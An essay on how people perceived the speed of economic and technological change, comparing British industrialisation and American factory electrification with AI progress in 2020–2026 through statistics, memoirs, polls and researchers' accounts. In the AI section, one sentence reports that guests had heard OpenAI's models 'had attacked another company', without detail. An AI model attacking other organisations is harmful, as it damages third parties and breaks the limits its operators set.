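| Period | Energy from coal, thousand terajoules a year | All energy, thousand terajoules a year | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–1570 | 7 | 65 | 11% |
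| 1700–1709 | 84 | 169 | 50% |
| 1750–1759 | 141 | 231 | 61% |
| 1800–1809 | 409 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850–1859 | 1,689 | 1,835 | 92% |

When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, coal already supplied well over half of the country's energy. Economists who thought land limited growth were wrong about the present as well as the future. But coal use per head grew steadily, doubling about every fifty years (1.4 per cent a year) for three centuries, so no single decade would have alerted anyone. For most of that time, coal also provided only heat. Muscles, wind and water still did the mechanical work, and muscles needed food from the land. The limit that Smith described therefore still partly applied until steam engines became common.

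Failing to predict sustained growth is different from failing to notice machines, and there is some evidence that Smith did both. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, finds no sign that Smith was aware of the coming transformation, even though Watt worked as an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow while Smith was teaching there. However, Watt left the workshop in 1765, four years before his patent, so a professor who walked past it would have seen a man mending instruments. Most of what there was to see at the time was the long growth of British manufactures, which Smith did recognise, as Hardy points out.

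Ricardo certainly noticed industrialisation, and he followed its effect on labour closely enough to reverse his position in public. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he added a chapter on machinery to his main book and announced that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change", as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) recount in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*.

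Historians disagree about the rest of Ricardo's outlook. Riello and O'Brien say that the classical economists gave technological change very little space. Berg, in *The Machinery Question and the Making of Political Economy 1815–1848*, argues that it was among the main theoretical concerns of Ricardo and his successors, and the reason they were optimistic. A review of her book in the London Review of Books raises the possibility that the familiar paradox of gloomy economists in an age of expansion comes from misreading Ricardo. The dispute is partly about how long he thought better machines could hold off the limit set by land. Wrigley's answer, "not indefinitely", is compatible with Ricardo being quite optimistic about the next few decades.

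Berg also suggests why so few people spoke of a transition. Those who lived through industrialisation experienced it as an argument about machines whose outcome they did not know. Mechanised factories might have been the start of an inevitable economic revolution, or one possible course that the country could change or abandon. Someone who knows that mechanised factories became dominant can easily mistake this uncertainty for a failure to notice the change.

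Less careful thinkers sometimes made more accurate predictions. In 1836 the enthusiast J. A. Etzler promised that science would produce "a thousand times more means for human happiness" than people could want. Although Ricardo had much better reasons for his view, Etzler was more accurate about the direction of living standards.

### Landowners, weavers and mill hands

A handloom weaver in Lancashire in 1815 could not ignore all this as a landowner in Sussex could. Weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. They fell by about 5 per cent a year, roughly ten times as fast as income per head was rising on Crafts's estimates. Power looms were still fairly rare in 1820, so much of the fall probably came from a glut of hand weavers, whom cheap machine-spun yarn had drawn into the trade.

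Between 1811 and 1816, workers known as Luddites broke machines in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire. Maneschi describes a public that marvelled at machinery while much of the working class saw it as a threat to their livelihood. The attacks show that some people felt the change acutely, but not all the machines they broke were new. Nottinghamshire's stocking frames were an Elizabethan invention, and the knitters' quarrel was largely about wages and shoddy goods. Machine-breaking also makes sense only to people who think their employers can still be made to give way, and to that extent the Luddites shared the uncertainty that Berg describes.

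Workers' own accounts are less gloomy than one might expect. Griffin (2013) draws on nearly 400 of them in *Working class autobiography in the industrial revolution* and finds that the biggest change was in the amount of work available. In the countryside even skilled men were often idle for part of the year, because their neighbours had no money to pay them. Towns needed people to build mills, mend machines, drive carts and bake bread, and many workers had jobs all year for the first time. They could also choose a church, attend a night school or join a union out of sight of the squire. In *Liberty's Dawn* (2014), Griffin concludes that industrialisation raised incomes and widened freedoms.

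Humphries, in *Through the Mill*, objects that people who write autobiographies are unusual. Their books have titles such as *Climbing the Ladder* and *From Workhouse to Lord Mayor*. Griffin's sample has 350 writers, and only 12 of those born in the countryside remained farm workers, far fewer than the censuses would suggest. Griffin would reply that some of the writers stayed very poor. John Hemmingway, who entered a Manchester cotton mill at eight, ended up in a cellar, living on parish relief after selling his furniture and wedding ring. But even if the writers came from ordinary families, as Humphries accepts, their later lives may not have been ordinary. Very few of them were women. The memoirs also show children starting work at younger ages, which is hard to reconcile with a general rise in fathers' pay.

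Historians can use the same memoir to support either side. By 1836, when he looked back on his life, the skilled textile worker Benjamin Shaw had buried his wife and four of his children and lost a leg to disease caused by his working conditions. Griffin uses him in a history of the "dawn of liberty", but Humphries thinks he is closer to the typical worker and experienced no such dawn.

Griffin and Humphries disagree about whether life got better, not about how quickly it changed. The memoirs can mislead about speed, as all recollections can, because the autobiographers wrote late in life and knew how things had turned out. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had trouble remembering their own expectations after a few months, while an autobiographer writing in 1850 about the first decade of the century was looking back forty years.

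The memoirs suggest that a slow national change could be abrupt for individuals. A boy who left a farm for a mill changed his hours, his home and his neighbours in a week, while the share of the population living in towns took decades to shift. Many thousands of such moves helped raise the number of English towns with more than 20,000 people from 15 in 1801 to 63 in 1851. A person who made one would have remembered it as the year of the move to Manchester, not as a turning point for Britain. The landowner who stayed put did not see these moves or their national total.

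### How the change got its name

The first people to call it an industrial revolution were mostly foreigners. Riello and O'Brien begin their list with the French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto in 1799, while Coleman dates the first French uses to the 1820s. Early writers often used the phrase to draw a comparison with the political revolutions of 1789 and 1830, and some applied it to a single place, such as the textile town of Rouen. In 1837 the economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England. Friedrich Engels, who had worked in his father's firm in Manchester, made the industrial revolution a central idea of his 1845 book on the English working class. He ranked it with the French Revolution in importance and thought it had created the proletariat.

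The English hardly used the phrase "industrial revolution", but this doesn't show that they had failed to notice industrialisation. According to Coleman, the phrase sounded wrong to them because "revolution" suggested the guillotine and "industry" still usually meant hard work, as when Adam Smith spoke of the industry of a porter. They talked about "manufactures", "machinery" and "the manufacturing system" instead. John Stuart Mill did use the phrase in 1848, when he wrote that the opening of foreign trade sometimes works "a complete industrial revolution" in a country. In later editions he toned this down to "a sort of industrial revolution".

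The name "Industrial Revolution" became common in English after Arnold Toynbee, an Oxford historian and social reformer, lectured on the subject in 1881–82. His friends published the lectures in 1884, after his death. Toynbee was born in 1852, too late to remember the period, so he relied on what others had written. Hardy credits him with combining the optimists' account of technical progress with the pessimists' account of misery. Both sides already agreed that there had been a sudden start in the late eighteenth century. The pessimism had more influence, and Winch (2012) recalls that E. P. Thompson called the resulting view the "classical catastrophic orthodoxy". This view spread well beyond universities. By 1914 more than half of the tutorial classes run by the Workers' Educational Association were studying economics or economic history, and the Industrial Revolution was a favourite topic.

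Toynbee's phrase "Industrial Revolution" can lead readers to expect economic change to have dates and crowds, as political revolutions do. It also groups Arkwright's water frame, the first Factory Act of 1802, the Luddites and the first railway between cities in 1830 into a single event. A student can now read about all four in an afternoon, but someone who remembered the water frame as new would have been old or dead by the time the railway opened.

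The name also makes it easy to generalise from a few places and industries to the whole country. Hardy points out that the usual account fits the area around Manchester but not Birmingham, where industry was older and workshops were smaller. Writers took cotton and steam as their examples because the trade figures were striking and the machines were famous, then described the results as a change in "Great Britain". Both free traders and factory reformers had political reasons to concentrate on the cotton mills. Writers also left out the slower growth of crafts and trade before 1760, which Smith and others had known about, and this omission makes the later changes look faster. Engels even repeated earlier writers' picture of country people vegetating happily until the machines arrived.

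Nobody has tested how much the label "Industrial Revolution" affects people's sense of speed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Southey, Liverpool and Huskisson were already describing a transformation within living memory decades before Toynbee was born. Witnesses looking back over thirty or forty years were the first to compress the change, and the name preserved their impression for people who had no memories to check it against. Altman expects past growth to look flat, but Britain's industrialisation came to look sudden.

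## The electrification of American factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David thought the same had happened with electricity. He wrote in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos, which generate electric current, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". A short version of the paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, appeared in 1990. Economists still use David's argument to explain how a technology can impress people for decades before it raises output much.

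David made up the remark to match Solow's. It describes the figures for 1900, and he did not find anyone who said it at the time. People in 1900 may have felt quite differently about electricity than the figures suggest.

### Motors and productivity, 1889–1929

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the first electric motors in factories to about 1883 and follows their spread over the next 45 years. The shares in the table come from horsepower figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, the longer report on which the 1983 article is based. The two productivity columns are indexes (1879 = 100).

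| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in American factories grew by 1.1 to 1.4 per cent a year in each of the three decades before the 1920s, and by 5.6 per cent a year during the 1920s. Over that decade, output rose 64 per cent, while hours worked fell 5 per cent and capital grew only 8 per cent. At the earlier pace, the same rise in output per hour would have taken about forty years. Growth sped up sharply, but the gain was spread over a decade and was not a discontinuity.

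The electric share shows no such break, rising by 20 to 28 percentage points in each decade after 1899. In percentage terms, motor capacity grew fastest from 1899 to 1909, at about 25 per cent a year, and slowest in the 1920s, at 8 per cent. In horsepower, the increase was smallest from 1899 to 1909, at 4 million, and largest in the 1920s, at 18 million. Someone who watched the percentage growth in motor capacity would have expected the effect on productivity too early.

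Steam power also kept growing for much of this time. Between 1899 and 1909 factories added about 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machinery directly, almost as much as the 4.1 million they added in electric motors. Most of the motors ran on current the factories generated themselves, increasingly with steam engines. A visitor to an industrial town in 1909 would have seen more steam power than ever, even though its share was falling quickly.

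### From shafts to separate motors

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Devine cites estimates that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

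The first factories to adopt electric motors changed none of this. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement beside the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This made sense where there was cheap water power a few miles away, because a wire could carry the power to the mill. A few older plants kept the arrangement for decades, including a shoe factory in Maine that used it until 1962.

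From the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors for about a mile of shafting. A manager could now shut down one department while the rest kept working. This typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so even the largest of these savings lowered total cost by less than 1 per cent, and electricity would have seemed a minor improvement to anyone who judged it by the coal bill.

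The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive. Shafts lose power along their length, so mill owners had stacked machines on several floors to keep them near the engine. Electric wiring let them spread production over a single storey and arrange machines in the order the work followed. Workers no longer had to carry half-finished goods back and forth, which mattered because moving materials accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Removing the overhead belts made room for travelling cranes and skylights, and buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to hold up the shafting.

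Manufacturers reported large increases in output. F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, said in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as belts. These men were speaking to fellow enthusiasts at engineering societies, and people from factories where motors had disappointed were less likely to give talks, so the reports are better evidence of how the gains came about than of their usual size.

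Unit drive also affects the figures in the table. A shared motor only has to meet the average demand of its group, while separate motors must each meet the peak demand of one machine, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Suppose a factory runs half its machines from a 100-horsepower steam engine and half from a 100-horsepower motor. If it replaces the motor with separate ones totalling 500 horsepower, the electric share of its horsepower rises from 50 to 83 per cent, even though no more machines run on electricity. Part of the rise between 1919 and 1929 therefore came from a change in how factories used electricity.

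### Why owners kept the old plant

David's main explanation for the delay is that old factories still worked. Suppose a paid-off steam mill makes a bale of cloth for $95 in running costs. A new electric mill could do it for $85, but repaying the construction cost adds $15 a bale, for a total of $100, so the steam mill's owner should keep it. Someone without a mill would have to pay for construction either way, so they should choose electricity at $100 a bale over steam at $110. Both owners are well informed and sensible, yet electricity spreads only as fast as old mills wear out or demand requires new ones.

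Machine-tool makers also had to adapt. In 1904 some of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for separate motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Utilities had to grow before small firms could buy power. In 1909 factories generated their own current for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but in 1919 utilities supplied the current for 57 per cent.

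Engineers foresaw the spread of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, long before it happened. By 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to be driven this way, and one engineer, G. S. Dunn, was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon follow. But unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought it hard to say in general whether it was better than group drive. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, calls this "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of older people, because it means seeing the distant future clearly but not the immediate obstacles.

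This diagnosis relies partly on hindsight. Devine wanted to explain how unit drive won, so he had reason to quote the engineers who had predicted it. Others at the same meetings defended group drive with good arguments about cost, and a listener in 1904 could not have known which system would win.

### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, called a purely technological explanation of the 1920s productivity surge inadequate. They found that total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. They still give electricity a central role, partly because utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17 and partly because the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new plants.

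They also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914. The war interrupted it, and new laws in the early 1920s stopped it from resuming. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier, and workers changed jobs less often. Costlier labour gave firms a reason to stop paying people to carry things around, and electric motors allowed them to redesign the work.

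Output per hour and output per unit of capital both rose, and the industries that gained most on one measure tended to gain on the other. That is what one would expect if factories were getting more from the machines and people they already had. If expensive labour had simply led firms to buy more machines, output per hour would have risen but output per unit of capital would have fallen.

The surge was also broad. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the decade before. David and Wright take this as a sign of a common cause. Electricity reached all of these industries, but so did higher wages and the investment boom, so the breadth of the surge doesn't show how much each contributed. New management methods were spreading too. According to Devine, Ford cut the time from ore to finished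 car from 14 days to 3.4 within five years by controlling its supplies from the mine onwards. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, conclude that the effect of a new technology typically depends on such coincidences of timing. If so, even an observer in 1910 who fully understood electric motors could not have predicted when the surge would come, because it depended partly on a war and on immigration law.

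They also note that later economists and historians have largely overlooked this break in productivity. Britain's slow growth before 1830 became famous as the Industrial Revolution, but America's much faster growth a century later has no popular name, and most people remember the 1920s for jazz and the stock market.

### How much individual factories gained

Until recently, estimates of electricity's effect relied on totals for whole industries, because the government had destroyed the census records of individual factories from this period. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) instead uses reports from North Carolina's labour department on 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over those years, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent.

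Electrified mills were about 12 per cent more productive than the others, but better-run mills may have been quicker to electrify. Damron therefore measured how each mill changed after it electrified, relative to mills that did not electrify at the same time. Output per worker rose by 10 per cent and total factor productivity by 9 per cent. The mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth, and extra machines and power per worker explain little of the gain. Reorganisation is therefore the most likely cause, although Damron could not observe the mills' layouts directly.

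These estimates are averages, so they don't show whether a mill gained at once or over several years. But mills reported the value of their output only from 1912, so the before-and-after comparison depends on mills that switched between then and 1926. Those mills must have gained within fourteen years, and most of them probably gained much sooner. A factory therefore didn't need forty years to benefit from electricity. The national figures were slow to rise largely because many factories adopted electricity late and others kept their shafts for a long time.

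A gain of 10 per cent per factory is far too small to explain by itself the 72 per cent rise in output per hour during the 1920s. If a quarter of American factories electrified during the decade, roughly matching the rise in the electric share, and each gained 10 per cent, average output per hour would rise by 2.5 per cent. Damron found that, outside textiles, electrified plants produced over 30 per cent more per worker than others. Even if electricity caused that whole gap, the same calculation gives a rise of less than 8 per cent.

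Most of the surge must therefore have come from something else. Factories that already had electricity may have gained when they moved to unit drive, which a comparison between mills with and without electricity would miss. Cotton mills, with their rows of identical machines, probably also had less to gain from a new layout than car factories did. The rest would have come from the wages, management and investment that David and Wright describe. Damron cites earlier studies, including David's, that attribute a quarter to a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to electricity. Those studies use national totals, and the evidence from the mills makes the upper end of that range harder to believe unless redesigned factories gained much more than the average mill.

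Damron's evidence on who electrified partly supports David's account of the delay. Mills that ran on steam switched more readily than those that ran on water power, which cost little once the wheel and dam were built. But factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to have electricity, while those between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely to have it than those further off. Some owners who seemed to cling to old equipment may have had no power line to connect to.

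### Crowds, households and farms

Electricity astonished people long before they found it useful. *Steam and Electricity, Part 1* (2023) describes a craze for electrical marvels in the 1830s, when the battery had existed for decades but had little practical use. In March 1880, the town of Wabash, Indiana, lit four arc lamps above its courthouse, and a local newspaper reported that men fell on their knees. In *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988), the historian Carolyn Marvin describes electric light in these years as a public spectacle and reports that some people expected it to be used to project messages onto clouds.

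People also feared electricity decades before it mattered to productivity. *The Old AI* recounts that in 1882, when electricity had barely reached the factories, the British Parliament asked a society of electrical engineers to write rules against fires from electric lighting.

The best-known witness to electricity's power is Henry Adams, an American historian who visited the Paris exhibition of 1900, the year David chose for his imaginary remark. In his autobiography Adams wrote that he came to feel the forty-foot dynamos "as a moral force, much as the early Christians felt the Cross". He was writing several years later and for literary effect, but he took the feeling seriously enough to attempt a calculation. In 1904 he proposed a law of accelerating progress based on how quickly coal output doubled, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025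 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Adams found rapid change in the economic statistics of his day because he looked at coal rather than productivity.

Adams was not typical, and later writers quote him partly because he seems prophetic. A 1979 article in EPRI Journal, published by the American electricity industry's research institute, claims that people in the last quarter of the nineteenth century "sensed themselves on the brink of something momentous". Some surely did, but a writer who knows what followed can easily attribute the feeling to everyone.

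Electricity reached most homes much later than these spectacles. According to the Census Bureau's historical figures, about a third of American homes had it in 1920 and about two-thirds in 1930. Only a tenth of farms had it in 1930, because utilities saw little profit in running miles of line to a single customer. After 1935 a federal agency, the Rural Electrification Administration, lent farmers' cooperatives money to build their own lines, and by 1950 more than three-quarters of farms had electricity.

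For a family on one of those farms, electricity arrived on a particular day. Robert Caro's *The Path to Power* (1982) tells of a Texas family who drove home one evening in 1939 and thought their house was on fire, because the lights had come on while they were out. Edison had been selling electricity for 57 years by then. The family knew what electric light was but were still startled to see it in their own windows. Families could buy a pump and a washing machine later, when they could afford them, so even here only part of the change was sudden.

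In *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (After the American Century, 2025), the historian David Nye describes electricity reaching one market after another over more than fifty years. A woman born in 1870 could have seen an arc lamp as a child, wired a house in middle age and retired from a factory just as it was rearranging its machines. Her brother on a farm might not have had electricity until he was seventy. They could have given dates decades apart for when electricity changed their lives, and neither date would have matched the surge in productivity.

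Ford began to experiment with moving assembly lines in 1913, but according to After the American Century, its managers had no name for the system until after it had emerged. Workers noticed the change anyway, and so many quit that turnover passed 300 per cent that year. The company responded by doubling the average wage to five dollars a day. Nye observes that the assembly line "seems in retrospect to be an obvious technology", although it needed precisely interchangeable parts and a mass market as well as flexible power. In the 1920s, textile workers complained of the "stretch-out", in which employers raised productivity by making each of them tend more machines.

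Once people had electricity, they soon stopped noticing it. Feasley (2014) quotes Nye's observation that, shortly after people adopted it, "the self and the electrified world intertwined". Few people could have noticed their dependence growing from year to year, but each blackout showed how much they needed electricity by then. When the north-eastern United States lost power in 1965, the *New York Times* still had enough manual typewriters to write the next day's paper, which it printed in New Jersey. When Hurricane Sandy cut off power to millions of people in 2012, New Yorkers were asking strangers to charge their phones.

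### The parallel with computers

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David used the history of the dynamo to argue that computers would raise productivity after a transition lasting decades. The paper later became a standard reference for optimists about AI, and *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applies its argument to the newest systems.

One objection is that the computer paradox can be explained without the history of electrification. In 1997 the economist Daniel Sichel pointed out that computers were too small a part of the economy's capital to affect growth much. He estimated that hardware and software added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. Early cotton mills were likewise too small a part of Britain's economy to move national output. David accepts the point but says that it doesn't explain why total factor productivity growth in the United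 States fell from about 1.4 per cent a year in 1929–66 to almost nothing in 1966–89.

Other economists blamed faulty statistics, especially price indexes that overstated inflation and hid some of the growth. David calculated that a generous correction would raise growth after 1966 only to between 0.6 and 1.1 per cent a year, still below the earlier rate. If the same error had existed before 1966, the correction would explain even less of the slowdown. The shift towards services, whose output is hard to measure, explained only about 12 per cent of the slowdown in labour productivity. He concluded that measurement problems explained part of the slowdown but could not replace the slow transition as an explanation.

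David's own explanation does not easily account for the collapse either. The history of electric motors shows why a new technology might take decades to raise growth, but not why growth should fall while the technology spreads. David suggested that firms waste money on failed experiments and that the new technology disrupts older businesses. That is reasonable, but it could explain almost any decade of slow growth. Growth in American factories' output per hour also slowed after 1889, from 2.4 to 1.4 per cent a year, but electric motors then provided too little power to have caused the slowdown.

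Nye objects that the two technologies spread differently. Electricity needed wires to millions of buildings and reached its markets one after another, while digital technology is now entering almost all sectors at once, over networks that already exist. A company that adopts new software may still have to reorganise its work, as factories did, but it doesn't have to wait for a power line or tear down a four-storey mill. If so, newer technologies may follow the same order of events as the dynamo even without its forty-year delay.

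David warned against taking the analogy literally. When he wrote in January 2000, American labour productivity growth had recently recovered to around 2 per cent a year, which seemed to support the analogy, but the revival faded in the mid-2000s. The analogy is also easier to believe because we know that electricity succeeded. In the same paper, David recalls the unfulfilled promise that atomic power would be "too cheap to meter". A technology that newspapers covered widely but that did not show up in the productivity statistics could have turned out like either electricity or atomic power.

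## How people have experienced AI progress since 2020

AI progress since 2020 has been recorded in dated test scores, regular opinion polls, and reactions that specialists publish within hours. Historians of steam and electricity have poorer records, and must infer from scattered diaries and speeches how fast people thought things were changing. Mathematicians and programmers describe a sudden change in their own work. Most American adults now use AI every week, but fewer than one in five say it heavily influences their daily routine. Even so, nearly two-thirds think it is developing too fast.

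### Progress that few people could see

At the start of 2025, many newspapers suggested that AI progress had slowed. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, argued that it had continued but become invisible to most people. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, and by September 2024 an OpenAI model had overtaken human experts. On a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4 to about 72 per cent in a year. Few people do graduate-level science or repair software, so few could see either gain, but they did see chatbots fail to count the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would stop paying attention.

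Some of the largest gains since then have been just as hard for outsiders to see. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model got 8 per cent of them right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2 per cent, so the best score rose by about three percentage points a month. The newer model could use tools, which makes the scores less comparable, but tools alone are unlikely to explain a ninefold increase. People who can't answer such questions usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so they would learn of the improvement only from the score.

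Progress also sped up. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. It grows a little more than threefold in a year at the first rate and eight- to sixteenfold at the second. Steady doubling would produce the same growth factor every year, so anyone who compared each year's growth with the last had a chance of noticing the acceleration.

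By the autumn of 2026, AI was also achieving things that outsiders could recognise. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. People who could not follow the proof could still understand that a famous problem had gone from unsolved to solved, which is easier to notice than a rising test score.

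### A mathematician's reactions, month by month

In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described how AI had helped him with a proof about quantum computing. He thought AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper but could help an expert who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A year later, Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the singularity had started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloaded the dishwasher, but he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. By 8 November open problems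 were being solved too fast for him to write about each one, but he did write about the proof of a conjecture named after him in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts a dinner on 19 November at which someone asked its writer whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He woke the next morning to the news that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved it with the company's models.

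Five days later, the proof already felt to Aaronson "like last week's news". *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) also mentions a paper that Yupan Liu had posted a few days earlier. Liu had used AI to help prove that a certain kind of quantum protocol needs only two messages to reach its full power. Aaronson writes that this would have been one of the best results of 2025 in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, but that he now had to remind himself it had happened.

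This resembles how Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual weather, except that it took days instead of years. But Aaronson had not lost his baseline, since he could say exactly how the result would have ranked in 2025. In the same post, he wrote that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of a singularity. He had stopped reacting to one result among dozens but was still astonished by the total. His posts cover only three months, so they can't show whether the astonishment will last.

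Aaronson accuses other people of resetting their baseline. They say they will take AI seriously when it solves a great mathematical problem, and after it does, they choose a harder test. He proposes instead to imagine sending the news of recent weeks back twenty years and ask whether it would have looked like the start of a singularity. He thinks it would have. Southey used his Spanish traveller in much the same way. But Aaronson's test depends on what computer scientists would have said in 2006, and he is recalling that with knowledge of what happened later. Changing the test can also be reasonable. Someone who expected a machine that could solve Navier–Stokes to be able to do everything else has learned that one ability doesn't guarantee the others.

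### Returning to work after three months

Jack Clark of Anthropic noticed the change in software after time away. In his newsletter, Import AI, he lists how he used AI over three years. It checked his work for typos in the summer of 2023, collected material from the newsletter in mid-2024, and by 2026 was reading hundreds of papers and turning them into graphs. Most of these steps look small compared with the one before.

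Clark went on paternity leave in November 2025 and came back in late February 2026. While he was away, Anthropic released a new model. Some of his colleagues had stopped writing code entirely and instead assigned work to the model and checked the results. Clark had tried the model at home and knew it was good, but he hadn't realised how much it had changed the company. He was like the foreign visitors to Manchester, who compared the mills with what they had left at home.

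Clark's colleagues may have found those months just as abrupt, because their own jobs changed, but he says little about how it felt to them. He also has a financial interest in describing such changes, since he co-founded a company that profits when people believe its models are transforming work. Even so, he manages people, and the change he saw was real: when he returned after three months away, engineers were no longer writing code.

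Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, came to the opposite conclusion after its writer spent a few weeks away for a wedding. AI was "still a rounding error in everyday life". He had used it for searches and to make a seating chart. Guests had heard that OpenAI's models had attacked another company but didn't know what to make of it. Interconnects contrasts this with earlier industrial revolutions, which gave people cheap clothes, sewing machines and bicycles. The comparison is harsh, because those goods arrived over more than a century and AI is, by the newsletter's own estimate, in the first five years of a fifty-year process.

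### What the public and workers report

For *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,505 American adults in May 2026. In the week before, 65 per cent had used a chatbot or another large language model, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. But only 18 per cent said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine. Another 45 per cent expected it to do so within five years, and 16 per cent thought it would never affect them significantly.

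Use of AI has spread much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, while only a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, almost forty years after Edison began selling it. However, people can use AI once a week without reorganising their lives around it, just as a household could have one electric lamp and otherwise live as before.

Use at work is less common. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28 per cent of employees use AI at least weekly. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that people who use it at work say it makes them faster and more creative, but also that these people were more likely to have good jobs already. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in collaboration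 or mental effort. Each task takes less time but the work is organised as before, which sounds like the factories that put an electric motor in the basement and kept the old shafts and belts.

Workers' worries about losing their jobs have grown faster than their reported job losses. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27 per cent feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. In a poll of 1,250 employed adults, described in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), only about 3 per cent had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 per cent had taken a job that AI had created and 9 per cent had received a promotion linked to it. But the poll left out anyone who had lost a job and not found another.

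In September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). These answers are opinions about what the pace should be, so someone who expected rapid progress and dislikes it would answer "too quickly", as would someone surprised by it. The share who answered "too quickly" was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. Both groups live with the same AI, so their answers must partly reflect politics.

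Asking people whether AI has moved faster than they expected would not settle the matter either, because they would have to remember what they expected, and Fischhoff and Beyth's students remembered their expectations poorly after a few months. For a good measure, researchers would need to record people's expectations first and compare them with events later, as they have done with professional forecasters but seldom with the general public.

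### Faster research, slower experiments

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports from the same survey that for 44 per cent of the scientists, the main bottleneck had moved over two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

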